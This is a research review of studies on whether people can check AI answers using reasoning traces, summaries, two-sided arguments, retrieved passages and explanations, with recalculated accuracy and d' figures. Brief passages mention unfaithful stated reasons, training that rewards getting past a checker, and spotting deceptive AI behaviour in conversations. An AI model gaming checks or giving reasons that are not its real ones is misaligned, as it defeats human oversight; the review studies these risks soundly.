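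Faithfulness matters more for some answers than for others. A checker who can follow a valid proof can confirm the theorem without knowing whether the model used that proof to reach its answer. But if the answer is a judgement that the text can't establish, such as which of two job applicants is stronger, the reader depends on the stated reasons being the real ones. Even a faithful trace can contain mistaken reasoning.

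### Five groups, one set of problems

The exam-problem study had five groups of 25 people. One group saw the bare answer, and the others saw R1's trace, a summary of the trace, an argument for the answer, or two-sided arguments. DeepSeek V3, another model from the same company as R1, wrote the arguments. The researchers wanted participants who could not solve most of the problems, because people who can solve a problem don't need the explanation.

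In the table, false trust is the share of accepted answers that were wrong. The accuracy and discrimination (d′) columns are calculated from the acceptance rates. The paper also reports a second set of accuracy figures, which differ from those in the table by up to 1.3 points.

| What people saw | All answers accepted | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | False trust | Accuracy | d′ |
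|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 57.3% | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% | 53.1% | 0.16 |
| Argument for the answer | 66.0% | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% | 58.0% | 0.44 |
| Summary of the trace | 58.5% | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% | 57.5% | 0.39 |
| Full trace | 64.5% | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% | 60.5% | 0.57 |
| Arguments for and against | 57.3% | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% | 60.4% | 0.54 |

Many studies report only precision (the share of accepted answers that are right) and recall (another name for H). F follows from these and the base rate p:

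F = H × p / (1 − p) × (1 − precision) / precision

Half the answers here were right, so p / (1 − p) is 1. The paper's precision and recall for the trace, 57.9% and 76.0%, give an F of 55.3% and a d′ of 0.57. The same calculation gives d′ values of 0.19, 0.46, 0.32, 0.57 and 0.54, in the order of the table, so the ranking is the same whichever of the paper's tables one uses.

### Whether only two-sided arguments help

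Palod and colleagues conclude that only the two-sided arguments helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, but their figures contradict both of their reasons. They write that only this condition brought false trust below that of the answer-only group, but the other four groups all had lower false trust than the answer-only group. They also write that people accepted more right answers and rejected more wrong ones than the answer-only group only in this condition. But people who saw the summary also did both, and people who saw the full trace did so by a very small margin.

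In these figures, the trace raised acceptance of right answers by almost 15 points without changing acceptance of wrong ones, which would improve accuracy at any base rate. But there is too little data to rely on this. Each d′ has a standard error of about 0.18, and the difference between two groups has a standard error of about 0.26. The gains in d′ over the bare answer, 0.41 for the trace and 0.38 for the two-sided arguments, are each only about one and a half standard errors.

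The researchers' own significance tests account for differences between people and between problems, and compare every other group with the one that saw two-sided arguments. The odds of a correct verdict were almost identical for the group that saw the trace (odds ratio 1.01, p = 0.933) and 28% lower for the group that saw the answer alone (p = 0.032). The tests don't compare the trace directly with the answer alone, but dividing one odds ratio by the other gives 1.40 in favour of the trace, the same advantage that the two-sided arguments had. That advantage is uncertain, because the simple difference in accuracy, 7.3 points, has a 95% confidence interval from −2.6 to 17.0.

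One comparison on wrong answers was statistically significant. People who read only an argument for the answer had 1.73 times the odds of accepting a wrong answer compared with people who read both sides (p = 0.017). For the trace, the odds ratio was 1.40, which could be chance (p = 0.139). Overall, two of the twelve tests on people's verdicts were significant, with no stated correction for the number of tests.

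If we take the acceptance rates at face value, the choice between a trace and two-sided arguments depends on how often the AI is right and how bad it is to accept a wrong answer. People accept right answers 7.3 points more often with a trace than with two-sided arguments, and wrong answers 7.1 points more often, so their decisions are more accurate with a trace if the AI is right more than 49% of the time. If accepting a wrong answer is ten times as bad as rejecting a right one, the trace is better only if the AI is right more than 91% of the time.

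### Readers who knew the problem

Before seeing the AI's answer, participants said whether they knew how to solve the problem. Those who claimed to know immediately what the answer was had to give it first. The table shows accuracy, then false trust.

| What people saw | Knew the answer at once | Might solve it with more time | Could not solve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 80.0%, 29.2% | 47.4%, 51.0% | 46.7%, 54.3% |
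| Argument for the answer | 76.9%, 33.3% | 61.0%, 37.3% | 51.2%, 53.6% |
| Summary of the trace | 79.2%, 21.4% | 51.8%, 44.9% | 57.0%, 48.1% |
| Full trace | 63.6%, 33.3% | 61.7%, 41.3% | 58.9%, 43.9% |
| Arguments for and against | 61.5%, 28.6% | 64.0%, 35.7% | 56.7%, 45.9% |

People who knew the answer did best without help. Reading a long trace or a list of objections may have led some of them to abandon a correct verdict, though the percentages could come from counts as small as 7 out of 11 and 8 out of 13.

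Palod and colleagues recommend two-sided arguments for people who are unsure. The figures support this for people who might have solved the problem with more time. The summary helped this group least, possibly because it left out the steps they could have checked. People who could not solve the problem were most accurate, and had the lowest false trust, when they saw the full trace. All of these differences could be due to chance, because each group made only about 200 judgements and the table splits them three ways.

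After each verdict, participants said whether the AI's reasoning had helped them understand how it reached the answer. For traces, 56.5% of responses were positive, the lowest share for any kind of help. When participants found a trace helpful, they had accepted 86.7% of the answers, and 55.8% of their verdicts were right. When they found it unhelpful, they had accepted 35.6% of the answers, and 66.7% of their verdicts were right. The question came after the verdict, so some participants may have called a trace unhelpful because they had already decided that the answer was wrong.

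Based on the paper's percentages, 55% of the answers with "helpful" traces were right, compared with 44% of those with "unhelpful" ones. For summaries, the shares were 52% and 47%. A muddled trace may therefore be a weak sign that the answer is wrong, and summarizing the trace may hide that sign. The difference for traces is only about one and a half standard errors, so this is a guess worth testing with more people.

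### Errors that readers miss

R1's wrong traces contain whatever mistakes the model happened to make, so the exam-problem study can't show which kinds of mistake readers overlook. Park and colleagues controlled the kind of mistake by planting errors themselves. They had GPT-4V, a model that can interpret images, write clean chains of reasoning about 400 moral scenarios, each with a picture and a short text. They then edited most of the chains, either removing a sentence that the verdict depended on (an omission), rewriting a sentence to conflict with an earlier one (a contradiction), or adding a plausible detail that was in neither the picture nor the text (a hallucination).

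The researchers also varied whether the chain's verdict matched the label in the dataset they used, which records what most annotators thought.

| Chain of reasoning | Readers who reported an error | When the verdict matched the label | When it did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| No planted error | 15.5% | 4% | 27% |
| Omission | 39.4% | 31% | 48% |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 55% | 82% |
| Hallucination | 66.3% | 51% | 78% |

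With a false-alarm rate of 15.5%, d′ is 0.75 for omissions, 1.51 for contradictions and 1.44 for hallucinations. By this measure, readers were about twice as good at noticing that something was wrong with a contradictory reasoning chain as with an incomplete one.

A chain of reasoning might state that a contract ran for two years from March 2023 and has therefore expired. If a later sentence mentions a renewal in 2024, the reader only has to notice that the two sentences conflict. If the text never considers whether the contract was renewed, no sentence looks wrong, and the reader has to work out what a complete argument would need and notice what is missing. That is close to doing the task without the AI. People are also used to letting gaps pass in ordinary conversation, where speakers routinely leave out what they think is obvious. Park and colleagues suggest that some participants assumed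 the missing steps were obvious.

AI judges had the same difficulty. When the researchers asked one in general terms whether a chain contained an error, it found 31% of the omissions and raised false alarms on 20% of the clean chains. After they gave it definitions of the three error types, it found 79% with the same rate of false alarms. An instruction to look for missing premises raised detection to 90% but false alarms to 50%, so the judge was worse at telling chains with omissions from clean ones than with the definitions alone (d′ of 1.28 compared with 1.65). Definitions might help human readers too, but the researchers did not test this.

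The last two columns of the table suggest a larger problem, which is that many readers used the answer to judge the trace. Readers reported errors in 27% of the clean chains when the verdict differed from the label, but in only 4% when it matched. On a moral question, a reader can reasonably conclude that a chain with a wrong verdict must contain an error somewhere. But a checker reads the trace to judge the answer, and a reader who does the reverse learns little from the trace about an answer that already looks right. Participants who missed a planted error agreed with the verdict nearly as much as those who had read a clean chain (4.08 versus 4.21 on a seven-point scale), while those who reported an error agreed less (3.30).

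Readers also reported errors less often when a chain's wording was more confident. The rate was 50.4% for chains with hedged wording such as "might" or "perhaps", 47.0% for neutral wording and 40.5% for confident wording. These rates seem to include the clean chains, because they average 46%, close to the average for all four kinds of chain (48%) and well below the average for the three flawed kinds (58%). Confident wording may therefore have made readers less inclined to report any error, real or not. The drop was largest for omissions, which suggests that confident wording also led readers to miss some real errors.

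Real readers probably miss more than these participants did. Each participant had only one chain to read and knew it might contain an error, because the researchers asked about it.

### What readers make of long traces

A real trace can have dozens of steps, or more than a hundred. Chen, Sritharan and colleagues (2026), in *When the Chain Breaks*, gave nine experienced users of reasoning models a trace containing errors and asked them to understand it, find the faulty steps and work out the cause. Several complained that it was too long and had no summary. Four could not connect premises to conclusions because the model had corrected itself, branched off or gone back to revise earlier statements. One looked for errors where the model repeated itself. Others searched the web to check individual claims, which takes about as long as it would without the trace.

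Bhambri and colleagues measured the same burden with ratings. Four groups of 25 people saw five questions with answers, and each group got a different kind of supporting text. On a five-point scale, people rated how well they understood the reasoning at 3.46 for R1's raw traces, compared with 4.55 for summaries, 4.27 for explanations written afterwards and 4.56 for the traces built by an algorithm. Raw traces were also the most mentally demanding (4.65, compared with 2.87 for summaries) and by far the most frustrating.

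These ratings measure plausibility, even where the paper calls them something else. The "faithfulness" questions asked whether the text had major gaps and whether it agreed with the given facts, which a reader can judge without knowing how the model produced its answer. The researchers also kept only traces that had led R1 to a correct answer, so the ratings can't show whether people find a trace easier to follow when its answer is right.

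A text that is easier to follow isn't necessarily easier to check. In the exam-problem study, people who read the summary were no better at judging answers than people who read the full trace (57.5% compared with 60.5%), even though they had less to read.

### Tools that point to the faulty step

Chen and colleagues built ReasonDiag, an interface that is meant to keep the detail of a trace and do some of the searching for the user. A language model splits the trace into sentences, picks out those that make a checkable claim and links each one to the earlier sentences it relies on. A search tool then looks for evidence on the factual claims, and a program called a solver tests whether the conclusion of each logical step follows from its stated premises. The interface shows the steps along a line, marks suspected errors in red and draws arcs from them to the later steps that depend on them.

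A mathematics student used it on a 97-step calculation. She started from the final answer, followed the red links back and found a subtraction in which the model had borrowed from the thousands digit without reducing it. Another participant looked at a trace about a 1977 baseball season. The model had first qualified its figures with phrases such as "I'm not sure". In later steps it repeated the figures as settled facts, although it had checked nothing in between. A reader who skims to the end of such a trace, or reads only a summary of its conclusions, would miss the early qualifications.

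The automatic checks raise many false alarms. Chen and colleagues tested them on 13 traces with 1,171 checkable sentences, which human annotators had labelled. On average, the checks found 80% of the faulty sentences, but only 31% of the sentences they flagged were faulty. GPT-5 with a simple yes-or-no prompt found 66%, and 43% of its flags were correct. The researchers prefer to catch more errors and let people dismiss the false alarms. That works if people dismiss them, but red marks all over a sound trace could lead people to reject a right answer. Even a real error in the trace doesn't necessarily mean the answer is wrong, since the model may have corrected it a few steps later.

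Sixteen participants tried ReasonDiag on two traces and rated it 6.25 out of 7 for locating faulty steps and 6.00 for judging whether a solution was correct. No comparison group read the plain text, so these ratings don't show that it improved anyone's judgments.

*ReTrace* (Felder, 2025) compared two interactive visualisations of reasoning traces with the raw text in a controlled study. People understood the model's reasoning more accurately with either visualisation, and found it less effort. Understanding the reasoning is a step towards checking the answer, but the moral scenarios showed that people can follow a chain of reasoning comfortably and still fail to notice what is missing from it.

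*Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026) tested six ways of presenting the same reasoning with 50 participants. It measured which formats people preferred, how well they verified the outputs, and how well their trust matched the quality of the output. The three measures diverged, and adding more structure to the reasoning did not consistently improve people's evaluations. Developers who choose a format based on user preference could therefore pick one that makes people worse at checking.

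## What makes an explanation checkable

A reader can follow every step of a reasoning trace and still be unable to tell whether the answer is right. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that an explanation improves a decision only so far as it lets the person verify the AI's recommendation, and that most explanations fail to do this. They therefore consider faithfulness largely irrelevant to a single decision. For example, the weights of a large linear model describe exactly how it reached its answer but don't help anyone check it.

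Fok and Weld support the argument with 29 pairings of a task and a type of explanation from earlier experiments. In 21 of them, the explanation did not allow verification, and the person and the AI together were no more accurate than the better of the two alone. In five, the explanation did allow verification, and the two together were more accurate than either alone. The same was true in the other three, but a recommendation with only a confidence score had the same effect. The pairings fit the argument perfectly, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification after the results were public.

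### Confirming an answer and refuting it

Suppose a person asks an AI whether a maze has a way through. If the AI says yes, it can draw the path, and the person can confirm the answer by tracing the line and seeing that it never crosses a wall. If the line does cross a wall, the person learns only that this path doesn't work. Another path may exist, but the person would have to search for it. If the AI says no, it has nothing comparable to draw.

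Computer scientists call evidence like the drawn path a certificate. Finding one can take a very long time, but checking it is quick. An AI can show that 8,051 is not prime by writing 83 × 97, which a reader can check with one multiplication. It has no equally simple way to show a lay reader that 8,053 is prime. The reader would have to try dividing it by all 24 primes up to 89.

Counterexamples are certificates too. An AI that claimed n² + n + 41 is prime for every whole number n could list forty true examples, from n = 0 to n = 39. But n = 40 gives 1,681, which is 41 × 41, and that one case refutes the claim. Software tests are also better at revealing errors than at confirming that a program is correct, because a passed test shows only that the program works on that input.

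| The AI's claim | What it can show | If the check succeeds | If the check fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| The exit is reachable | A drawn path | The claim is true | Another path may exist |
| 8,051 is not prime | 83 × 97 | The claim is true | Other factors may exist |
| A general rule is false | A counterexample | The claim is true | Another counterexample may exist |
| A program works | Tests | It works on the tested inputs | The program or the test is wrong |
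| A defendant will reoffend | The factors behind the prediction | The reasons look sensible | The prediction may still be right |

The last row has no certificate. Age and criminal record correlate with reoffending, but what a person does also depends on things neither the AI nor the checker can see. A diagnosis from weak signals is nearly as hard to check. The features behind it occasionally reveal a blunder, and Fok and Weld give the example of an AI that diagnoses lung cancer from a mark on the scan outside the lung. They think checking the features rarely helps, because wrong answers often come with plausible reasons and right answers sometimes come with bad ones. A doctor who spots a bad reason still has to make the diagnosis from scratch.

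Overreliance is also hard to define for forecasts. If an AI gives two identical loan applications the same recommendation, and one borrower repays while the other defaults, then judged by outcomes, following the AI was right once and wrong once, although nobody could have told the cases apart. Fok and Weld propose judging reliance by whether the AI could be expected to do better than the person. For a task like this, the AI's record on similar cases is probably more useful than any explanation of the current one.

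Some explanations fall between the maze and the forecast in how easily a person can verify them. A line that covers 90% of the path through the maze leaves only a short stretch to search, and Fok and Weld expect that it would still help. They also consider a maze with three exits, where the AI has to name the exit with the shortest route. Drawing the path to that exit confirms little, because the person still has to find the shortest routes to the other two. Fok and Weld conjecture that this drawing would not make the person and the AI together perform better than either alone, but that drawing the shortest paths to all three exits would.

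Nobody seems to have tested the conjecture, and it has a gap. A legal 40-step path to an exit proves that the exit is at most 40 steps away, but it doesn't rule out a 30-step route. If the AI missed that shorter route, it would still draw three legal paths, and a person who compared them carefully would confirm the wrong exit.

### The cost of checking

If checking took no effort and never failed, people would accept the AI's answer whenever it was right and work out the rest alone. Their joint accuracy would be p + (1 − p) × h, where p is the AI's accuracy and h is the person's own accuracy on the questions the AI gets wrong. Fok and Weld imagine an AI that is right only 10% of the time helping someone who is right 80% of the time. Together they would be right 82% of the time, so even a very inaccurate AI would help slightly.

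Real checks take effort. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, propose that people weigh this effort against what they stand to gain, often without noticing that they do. Accepting the answer costs almost nothing. Their account amounts to a simple rule, which is to check when

(1 − p) × s × V > E

Here 1 − p is the chance that the AI is wrong, s is the chance that checking catches the error, V is the value of catching it, and E is the effort of checking, measured in the same units as V.

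They tested the account on 731 online participants. Each maze had four exits, one of them correct, and a simulated AI picked an exit. It was right on 80% of the mazes, about as accurate as people in a pilot (83.5%). The mazes measured 10 × 10, 25 × 25 or 50 × 50 squares. Some participants saw only the AI's exit, and others also saw its path highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the path crossed a wall.

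People who saw only the exit overrelied on the AI more with medium mazes than with small ones. Highlighting the path made no difference on small mazes, which people could solve about as quickly as they could check. On large mazes, it reduced overreliance and made people more accurate overall. The researchers also expected a reduction on medium mazes but did not find one.

They then made the explanation harder to use by replacing the highlighted path with written directions ("left, up, right" and so on). People given the directions accepted more wrong exits than people given the highlighted path, and about as many as people given no explanation. In two other versions, the error was easier to see because the line either stopped at the wall or turned blue after crossing it. None of the 15 people who saw the blue line accepted a wrong exit, but they saw only about three wrong mazes each, so the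 true rate could still be as high as 7%.

Participants also accepted fewer wrong exits when each correct maze earned them 50 cents than when it earned them one cent. In a final experiment, people chose between a maze with only the AI's suggested exit for 100 credits and a maze with an explanation for fewer credits. The software adjusted the lower offer to estimate how many credits each person would give up for the explanation. People gave up about 17 more credits for a highlighted path on medium mazes than on small ones, and about 19 more for a highlighted path than for written directions.

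The AI in these experiments is wrong 20% of the time. Suppose tracing a highlighted path catches 90% of its errors, and a person who catches one then finds the right exit. With a 50-cent bonus, a check is worth 0.2 × 0.9 × 50, or 9 cents. These experiments usually paid $4 for 20 minutes, or 20 cents a minute. For someone who values their time at that rate, the check is worth making if it takes less than 27 seconds, which is probably enough time to trace a coloured line but not to work through a long list of directions. With a one-cent bonus, the check is worth 0.18 cents, or about half a second of their time.

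If only money mattered, nobody would have checked anything for a cent, or for the flat fee that most participants got. Some did, so V must include motives such as wanting to be right or enjoying the puzzle. This makes the rule hard to refute, because almost any behaviour fits some choice of V and E. Vasconcelos and colleagues also use the rule to explain why Bansal and colleagues found no benefit from explanations. They suggest that the reviews were too easy and the arguments about exam questions too hard to follow. That may be true, but one could explain any null result this way afterwards. The maze experiments are better evidence because the researchers set the difficulty in advance.

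The rule also explains why a fluent argument discourages checking. The argument lowers the reader's estimate of 1 − p but barely changes s or E. To improve checking, an explanation has to raise s or lower E. A quoted passage can do this when one sentence settles a factual question. In Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023), Vasconcelos says that developers have few explanation methods that take much less work to check than the task itself, and adds, "Maybe we need to build some."

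Checking is less worthwhile when the AI is more accurate. If the AI in the example were right 99% of the time, the check with the 50-cent bonus would be worth less than half a cent, or just over a second of the person's time. People who follow the rule will stop checking a very accurate AI and miss its rare mistakes. Whether that is acceptable depends on V, which is far more than 50 cents for a drug dose or a bridge design.

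### Making people think first

A designer can also leave the explanation as it is and change when or how people see it. Doctors have long used checklists and diagnostic time-outs to interrupt snap judgements, and researchers call these cognitive forcing functions. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three of them with 199 people. For each photographed meal, participants picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI, which identified the right ingredient 75% of the time, suggested replacements and estimated how many carbohydrates each would save. Some people had to click a button to see the suggestion, some had to decide before seeing it and could then change their answer, and some had to wait 30 seconds for it. Others saw the suggestion and explanation immediately, or had no AI.

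When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people who saw its suggestion immediately agreed with it 64% of the time and found the right ingredient 8% of the time. People using the forcing designs agreed 48% of the time and found the right ingredient 27% of the time. People without AI found it 49% of the time on the same questions, so the forcing designs recovered a little under half of the lost accuracy.

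Overall accuracy on this part of the task hardly changed (56% without forcing and 57% with it). Since the AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, these figures imply that when it was right, people found the right ingredient about 72% of the time without forcing and 67% with it. Forcing raised accuracy by 19 points where the AI was wrong and lowered it by about five where it was right, though the drop could be due to chance. At those rates, forcing improves overall accuracy only if the AI is right less than 79% of the time. If accepting a wrong answer is ten times as bad as rejecting a right one, forcing is worthwhile until the AI is right about 97% of the time.

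People rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 compared with 2.64 on a five-point scale), and when the AI was wrong they did best with the designs they liked and trusted least. The benefit was also uneven when Buçinca and colleagues split participants by need for cognition, a measure of how much a person enjoys effortful thinking. On questions the AI got wrong, people in the upper half chose the best ingredient and replacement 11% of the time with forcing and 2% without. In the lower half the figures were 6% and 3%, a difference that could be chance.

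*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) compared lighter interventions on text written by GPT-4o. The 400 participants answered law-school logic questions and guessed how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in a jar, then saw advice and answered again. One group saw plain advice with an explanation. A second saw the same advice with a reminder to verify it, and a third saw it with the words the model was least sure of highlighted in red and pink. A fourth saw the reasoning without the final answer and had to infer it. The table covers the logic questions on which a person's first answer differed from the advice, with d′ calculated from the two rates.

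| Version of the advice | Switched to right advice | Switched to wrong advice | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 56% | 0.26 |
| Reminder to verify | 71% | 44% | 0.70 |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% | 0.36 |
| Final answer left out | 58% | 37% | 0.53 |

Highlighting lowered both rates by similar amounts, so it beats plain advice only if the AI is right in less than 56% of disagreements. Leaving out the answer beats plain advice if the AI is right in up to about 70% of disagreements. In the datasets that Berger and colleagues pooled, the AI was right in about 62% of disagreements, so highlighting would be slightly harmful and leaving out the answer slightly helpful.

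The reminder did best, which is odd because the same sentence appeared under both right and wrong advice. It may have prompted people to reread arguments they were able to judge, but the result may also be luck. Bo and colleagues made twelve comparisons on their main measure of appropriate reliance, the ratio of the two rates, and only this one reached significance (p = 0.04). The reminder had no such effect on guesses about the jar. Bo and colleagues also expect people to learn to ignore a warning that never changes.

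All three interventions made the advice seem less helpful. Leaving out the answer made the most work, because people who wanted to use the advice about the jar had to finish the calculation themselves. Many didn't, and the share who moved their guess at all towards good advice fell from 91% to 67%. People also judged their own decisions poorly, since on the logic questions their confidence rose more when they had wrongly followed or ignored the advice than when they had used it well.

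Forcing people to think gives them nothing new to check an answer with, so how much it helps depends on what they could have worked out alone. In daily use, an AI's mistakes probably do more harm than these experiments suggest, because many people ask a chat assistant before they form a view, while everyone in the experiment by Bo and colleagues had to answer first.

An explanation can also address the mistake the reader is likely to make. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) tested explanations that compare the AI's choice with the one the person would probably have made. People made the right decision 56% of the time with AI support and 31% without it. When the AI's suggestion was poor, they were right 14% of the time, compared with 29% for people without help.

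### Checks outside the maze

The mazes were easier to check than most real answers. The path shown was legal only when the exit was right, so checking the path was enough to check the answer. A real model can reach a right answer through invalid steps, or support a wrong answer with steps that all look valid. Vasconcelos and colleagues acknowledge that their explanations were unrealistically perfect, that little was at stake, and that some participants enjoyed the puzzles.

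Quick checks work in some real jobs. In *Comparing Zealous and Restrained AI Recommendations in a Real-World Human-AI Collaboration Task* (2024), annotators accepted, rejected or resolved boxes that an AI had drawn around faces. Starting from the AI's boxes, they found more of the faces in less time than people working alone, and they also did better than the AI alone. Annotators can tell at a glance whether a box contains a face, but to find a face the AI missed, they presumably have to search the whole image. Similarly, readers of a reasoning trace have to work out for themselves which step is missing.

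Results on broader tasks are less encouraging. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) showed people GPT-5-mini's two likeliest answers, each with a brief explanation, to questions on which the model had low confidence. People's accuracy on 122 test questions rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the model alone (37.7%). They gained 17.4 points on questions the model got right and 5.3 points, which could be due to chance, on those it got wrong. The suggestions helped most when they made checking easier, for example by giving people a specific hypothesis to look for in a long text. On tedious questions, people tended to take a wrong suggestion as a shortcut. They also fixed on the first suggestion and discounted the second, even when the second was right. That is a bad sign for the three-exits conjecture, which assumes that people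 will compare the options.

A check that is easy to run can also be easy to pass. Suppose right answers always pass it. The chance that an answer which has passed is right is then

p / (p + (1 − p) × (1 − s))

If an AI is right 80% of the time, and a check passes every right answer and catches 90% of the wrong ones, about 98% of the answers that pass are right. If the check catches only half of the wrong answers, that falls to 89%, and a checker who believes it catches 90% will accept wrong answers about five times as often as expected. This can easily happen with software, because an AI that misreads what a program is supposed to do may write tests that contain the same misreading, and the faulty program will pass them all. Training that rewards answers for getting past a checker could further reduce the share of errors the check catches.

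Xu and colleagues found a related problem when they had the model split each question into smaller ones and pass those it was unsure of to people. This raised accuracy by 25 points on a small number of questions about long texts, but it did not help with spotting deceptive behaviour by an AI in a conversation. Given a conversation about gardening, the model produced questions about gardening, which people could answer without considering whether the AI was behaving suspiciously.

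## Quotes, sources and retrieved passages

A sentence in a reliable source that settles a factual claim lets a checker verify the claim directly, much as a path drawn through a maze lets them verify the way out. Some systems therefore show the checker quotes, passages or search results without a verdict from the AI. This evidence-only help saves the checker a search and leaves the conclusion to them.

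### From search to conclusion

A reader might want to check the claim that only one spacecraft has visited Neptune and that the planet has more than 13 moons. A retrieval program searches a collection such as Wikipedia, ranks the passages by how well they match the claim and shows the top few. One passage might describe the Voyager 2 flyby in 1989 and another the number of moons. The reader has to find both facts and combine them. An AI model does this for the reader by writing a short explanation that the claim is true because Voyager 2 is the only spacecraft to have visited Neptune and the planet has 14 known moons.

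Readers have some chance of noticing a failed search, because the passages it returns usually don't settle the question. A wrong verdict is harder to notice because it gives them a finished conclusion. Drawing on research on automation in other fields, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) similarly note that automating the gathering of information often improves people's performance, while automating the decision makes them less able to catch errors.

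A program that finds sources by searching for the AI's answer favours text that resembles that answer, so a wrong answer may look better supported than it is. Searching for the user's question instead finds pages on the subject, whatever the AI answered.

### Faster with explanations, less misled with passages

In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) compared retrieved passages with explanations from GPT-3.5, an early model behind ChatGPT. Eighty people each judged 20 claims, half of them false. Other people had written the claims to fool readers, and verifying each claim took at least two sentences from Wikipedia.

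The researchers split the participants into five groups of 16. The first group saw only the claim. The second also saw the ten Wikipedia paragraphs that best matched it. The third saw the claim with a verdict and explanation that GPT-3.5 had written from those paragraphs. The fourth saw the claim with two explanations side by side, one arguing that it was true and the other that it was false. The fifth saw the claim with both the paragraphs and the third group's explanation.

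People judged 59% of claims correctly without help, 73% with retrieved paragraphs and 74% with an AI-generated explanation. They took 1.0 minutes to check a claim with the explanation and 2.5 minutes with the paragraphs.

GPT-3.5's verdict was right for 78% of the claims. The table shows how people did when it was right and when it was wrong. A person's judgment matches the verdict if it is correct when the verdict is right or incorrect when the verdict is wrong, so H and F follow from the first two columns, even for people who never saw the verdict. The last two columns and the overall figures for the bottom two rows are calculated from the first two columns.

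| What people saw | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong | Correct overall | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% | 59% | 0.25 | −0.15 |
| Paragraphs | 79% | 54% | 73% | 0.91 | −0.35 |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% | 74% | 0.74 | −0.76 |
| Explanations for both sides | 73% | 56% | about 69% | 0.76 | −0.23 |
| Paragraphs and explanation | 87% | 43% | about 77% | 0.95 | −0.65 |

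All four kinds of help improved discrimination. Compared with the paragraphs, the explanation raised agreement with right verdicts by 8 points and with wrong ones by 19, so it makes people more accurate only if the AI is right more than 70% of the time. GPT-3.5 was right slightly more often than that, so the two overall scores were nearly equal. If accepting a wrong verdict is ten times as bad as rejecting a right one, the threshold rises to 96%. These figures are rough because each group made only about 70 judgements on claims the AI got wrong.

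People took about as long over wrong explanations as over right ones. Many wrote that the explanations looked convincing, especially those that quoted the paragraphs, even when the quotes or reasoning were wrong. Among people who rejected a wrong explanation, the most common reason (40.7%) was that it contradicted itself. For example, a GPT-3.5 explanation labeled a claim about the death and burial of Charles Evans Hughes false, then gave details that confirmed it.

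The paragraphs averaged 188 words, so each claim came with nearly 1,900 words of text. That is too much to read in two and a half minutes at an ordinary pace, so people must have skimmed, helped by an interface that highlighted keywords.

People who saw the explanation along with the paragraphs took 2.7 minutes a claim, which removed the time saving. Si and colleagues conclude that showing both has no complementary benefit. Their figures are compatible with a gain of about four points in overall accuracy over the paragraphs alone, but groups of 16 people are too small to detect a gain of that size. People who saw both followed wrong verdicts more often than people who saw only the paragraphs (57% compared with 46%).

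The two-sided explanations reduced overreliance, making people more accurate when the AI's verdict was wrong but less accurate when it was right. They therefore work better than the one-sided explanation only if the AI is right less than 60% of the time. In 41.8% of their written reasons, people said they chose the side with the stronger argument. This fails when the model invents facts for the weaker side. For example, one false claim ranked Joe Torre third among baseball managers for career wins. The supporting argument repeated "third" and the opposing one correctly gave "fifth", so a reader without a source had little basis for choosing between them. In another 26.9%, people noticed that both arguments reached the same answer. GPT-3.5 had sometimes failed to argue for the wrong side, which gave people a useful clue.

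### Checking a table of extracted facts

Researchers and lawyers increasingly use AI to pull details out of documents into tables, and someone then has to check each entry. Irons and colleagues imitated this work with three articles about endangered animals. For each article, an AI had filled in five fields, such as the study's location and main finding, and on average 30% of the entries were wrong. The 162 participants, in three groups of 54, marked each entry as correct or incorrect. One group had the full article as a PDF, another had the three paragraphs that best matched the entry, and the third had an explanation written by an AI.

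The paper gives each group's overall acceptance rate, A, and its accuracy. With the base rate p, these are enough to work out H and F:

F = ½ × [1 + (A − accuracy) / (1 − p)]

H = [A + accuracy − (1 − p)] / 2p

The group with explanations accepted 86.5% of entries and judged 80.8% correctly. Dividing the 5.7-point difference by 30 gives 0.19, so F is 59.5%. H is (86.5 + 80.8 − 30) / 140, or 98.1%. The last four columns of the table are calculated this way. They are approximate because the researchers excluded some responses, which may have moved the share of wrong entries slightly away from 30%.

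| What people saw | Seconds per entry | All entries accepted | Accuracy | Right entries accepted | Wrong entries accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 | 71.5% | 85.7% | 90.9% | 26.3% | 1.97 | −0.35 |
| Three paragraphs | 33.0 | 64.7% | 83.1% | 84.1% | 19.3% | 1.87 | −0.07 |
| AI explanation | 25.4 | 86.5% | 80.8% | 98.1% | 59.5% | 1.83 | −1.15 |

The differences in accuracy between the groups could be due to chance (p = 0.08), and all three groups were about equally good at telling right entries from wrong ones. They differed in how readily they accepted entries. People with explanations accepted almost every right entry and more than half of the wrong ones, while people with paragraphs favored neither accepting nor rejecting. In a table of 1,000 entries with 300 errors, explanations would save about two hours of checking compared with paragraphs but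 let through about 120 more errors.

Judged by accuracy alone, the explanation beats the full article only if the AI is right more than 82% of the time, and beats the paragraphs if it is right more than 74% of the time. Many current models would pass both thresholds on articles this simple. All 15 of the model's own answers were correct, so the researchers had to ask it for "plausible but incorrect answers" to plant as errors. But if an error in the table is ten times as bad as a wasted recheck, the thresholds rise to 98% and 97%.

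The explanation also increased people's trust in the AI that had filled in the table. They rated that trust at 5.4 out of 7, compared with 4.3 in the group given paragraphs and 4.1 in the group given the article. Trust in the supporting material was about the same in all three groups.

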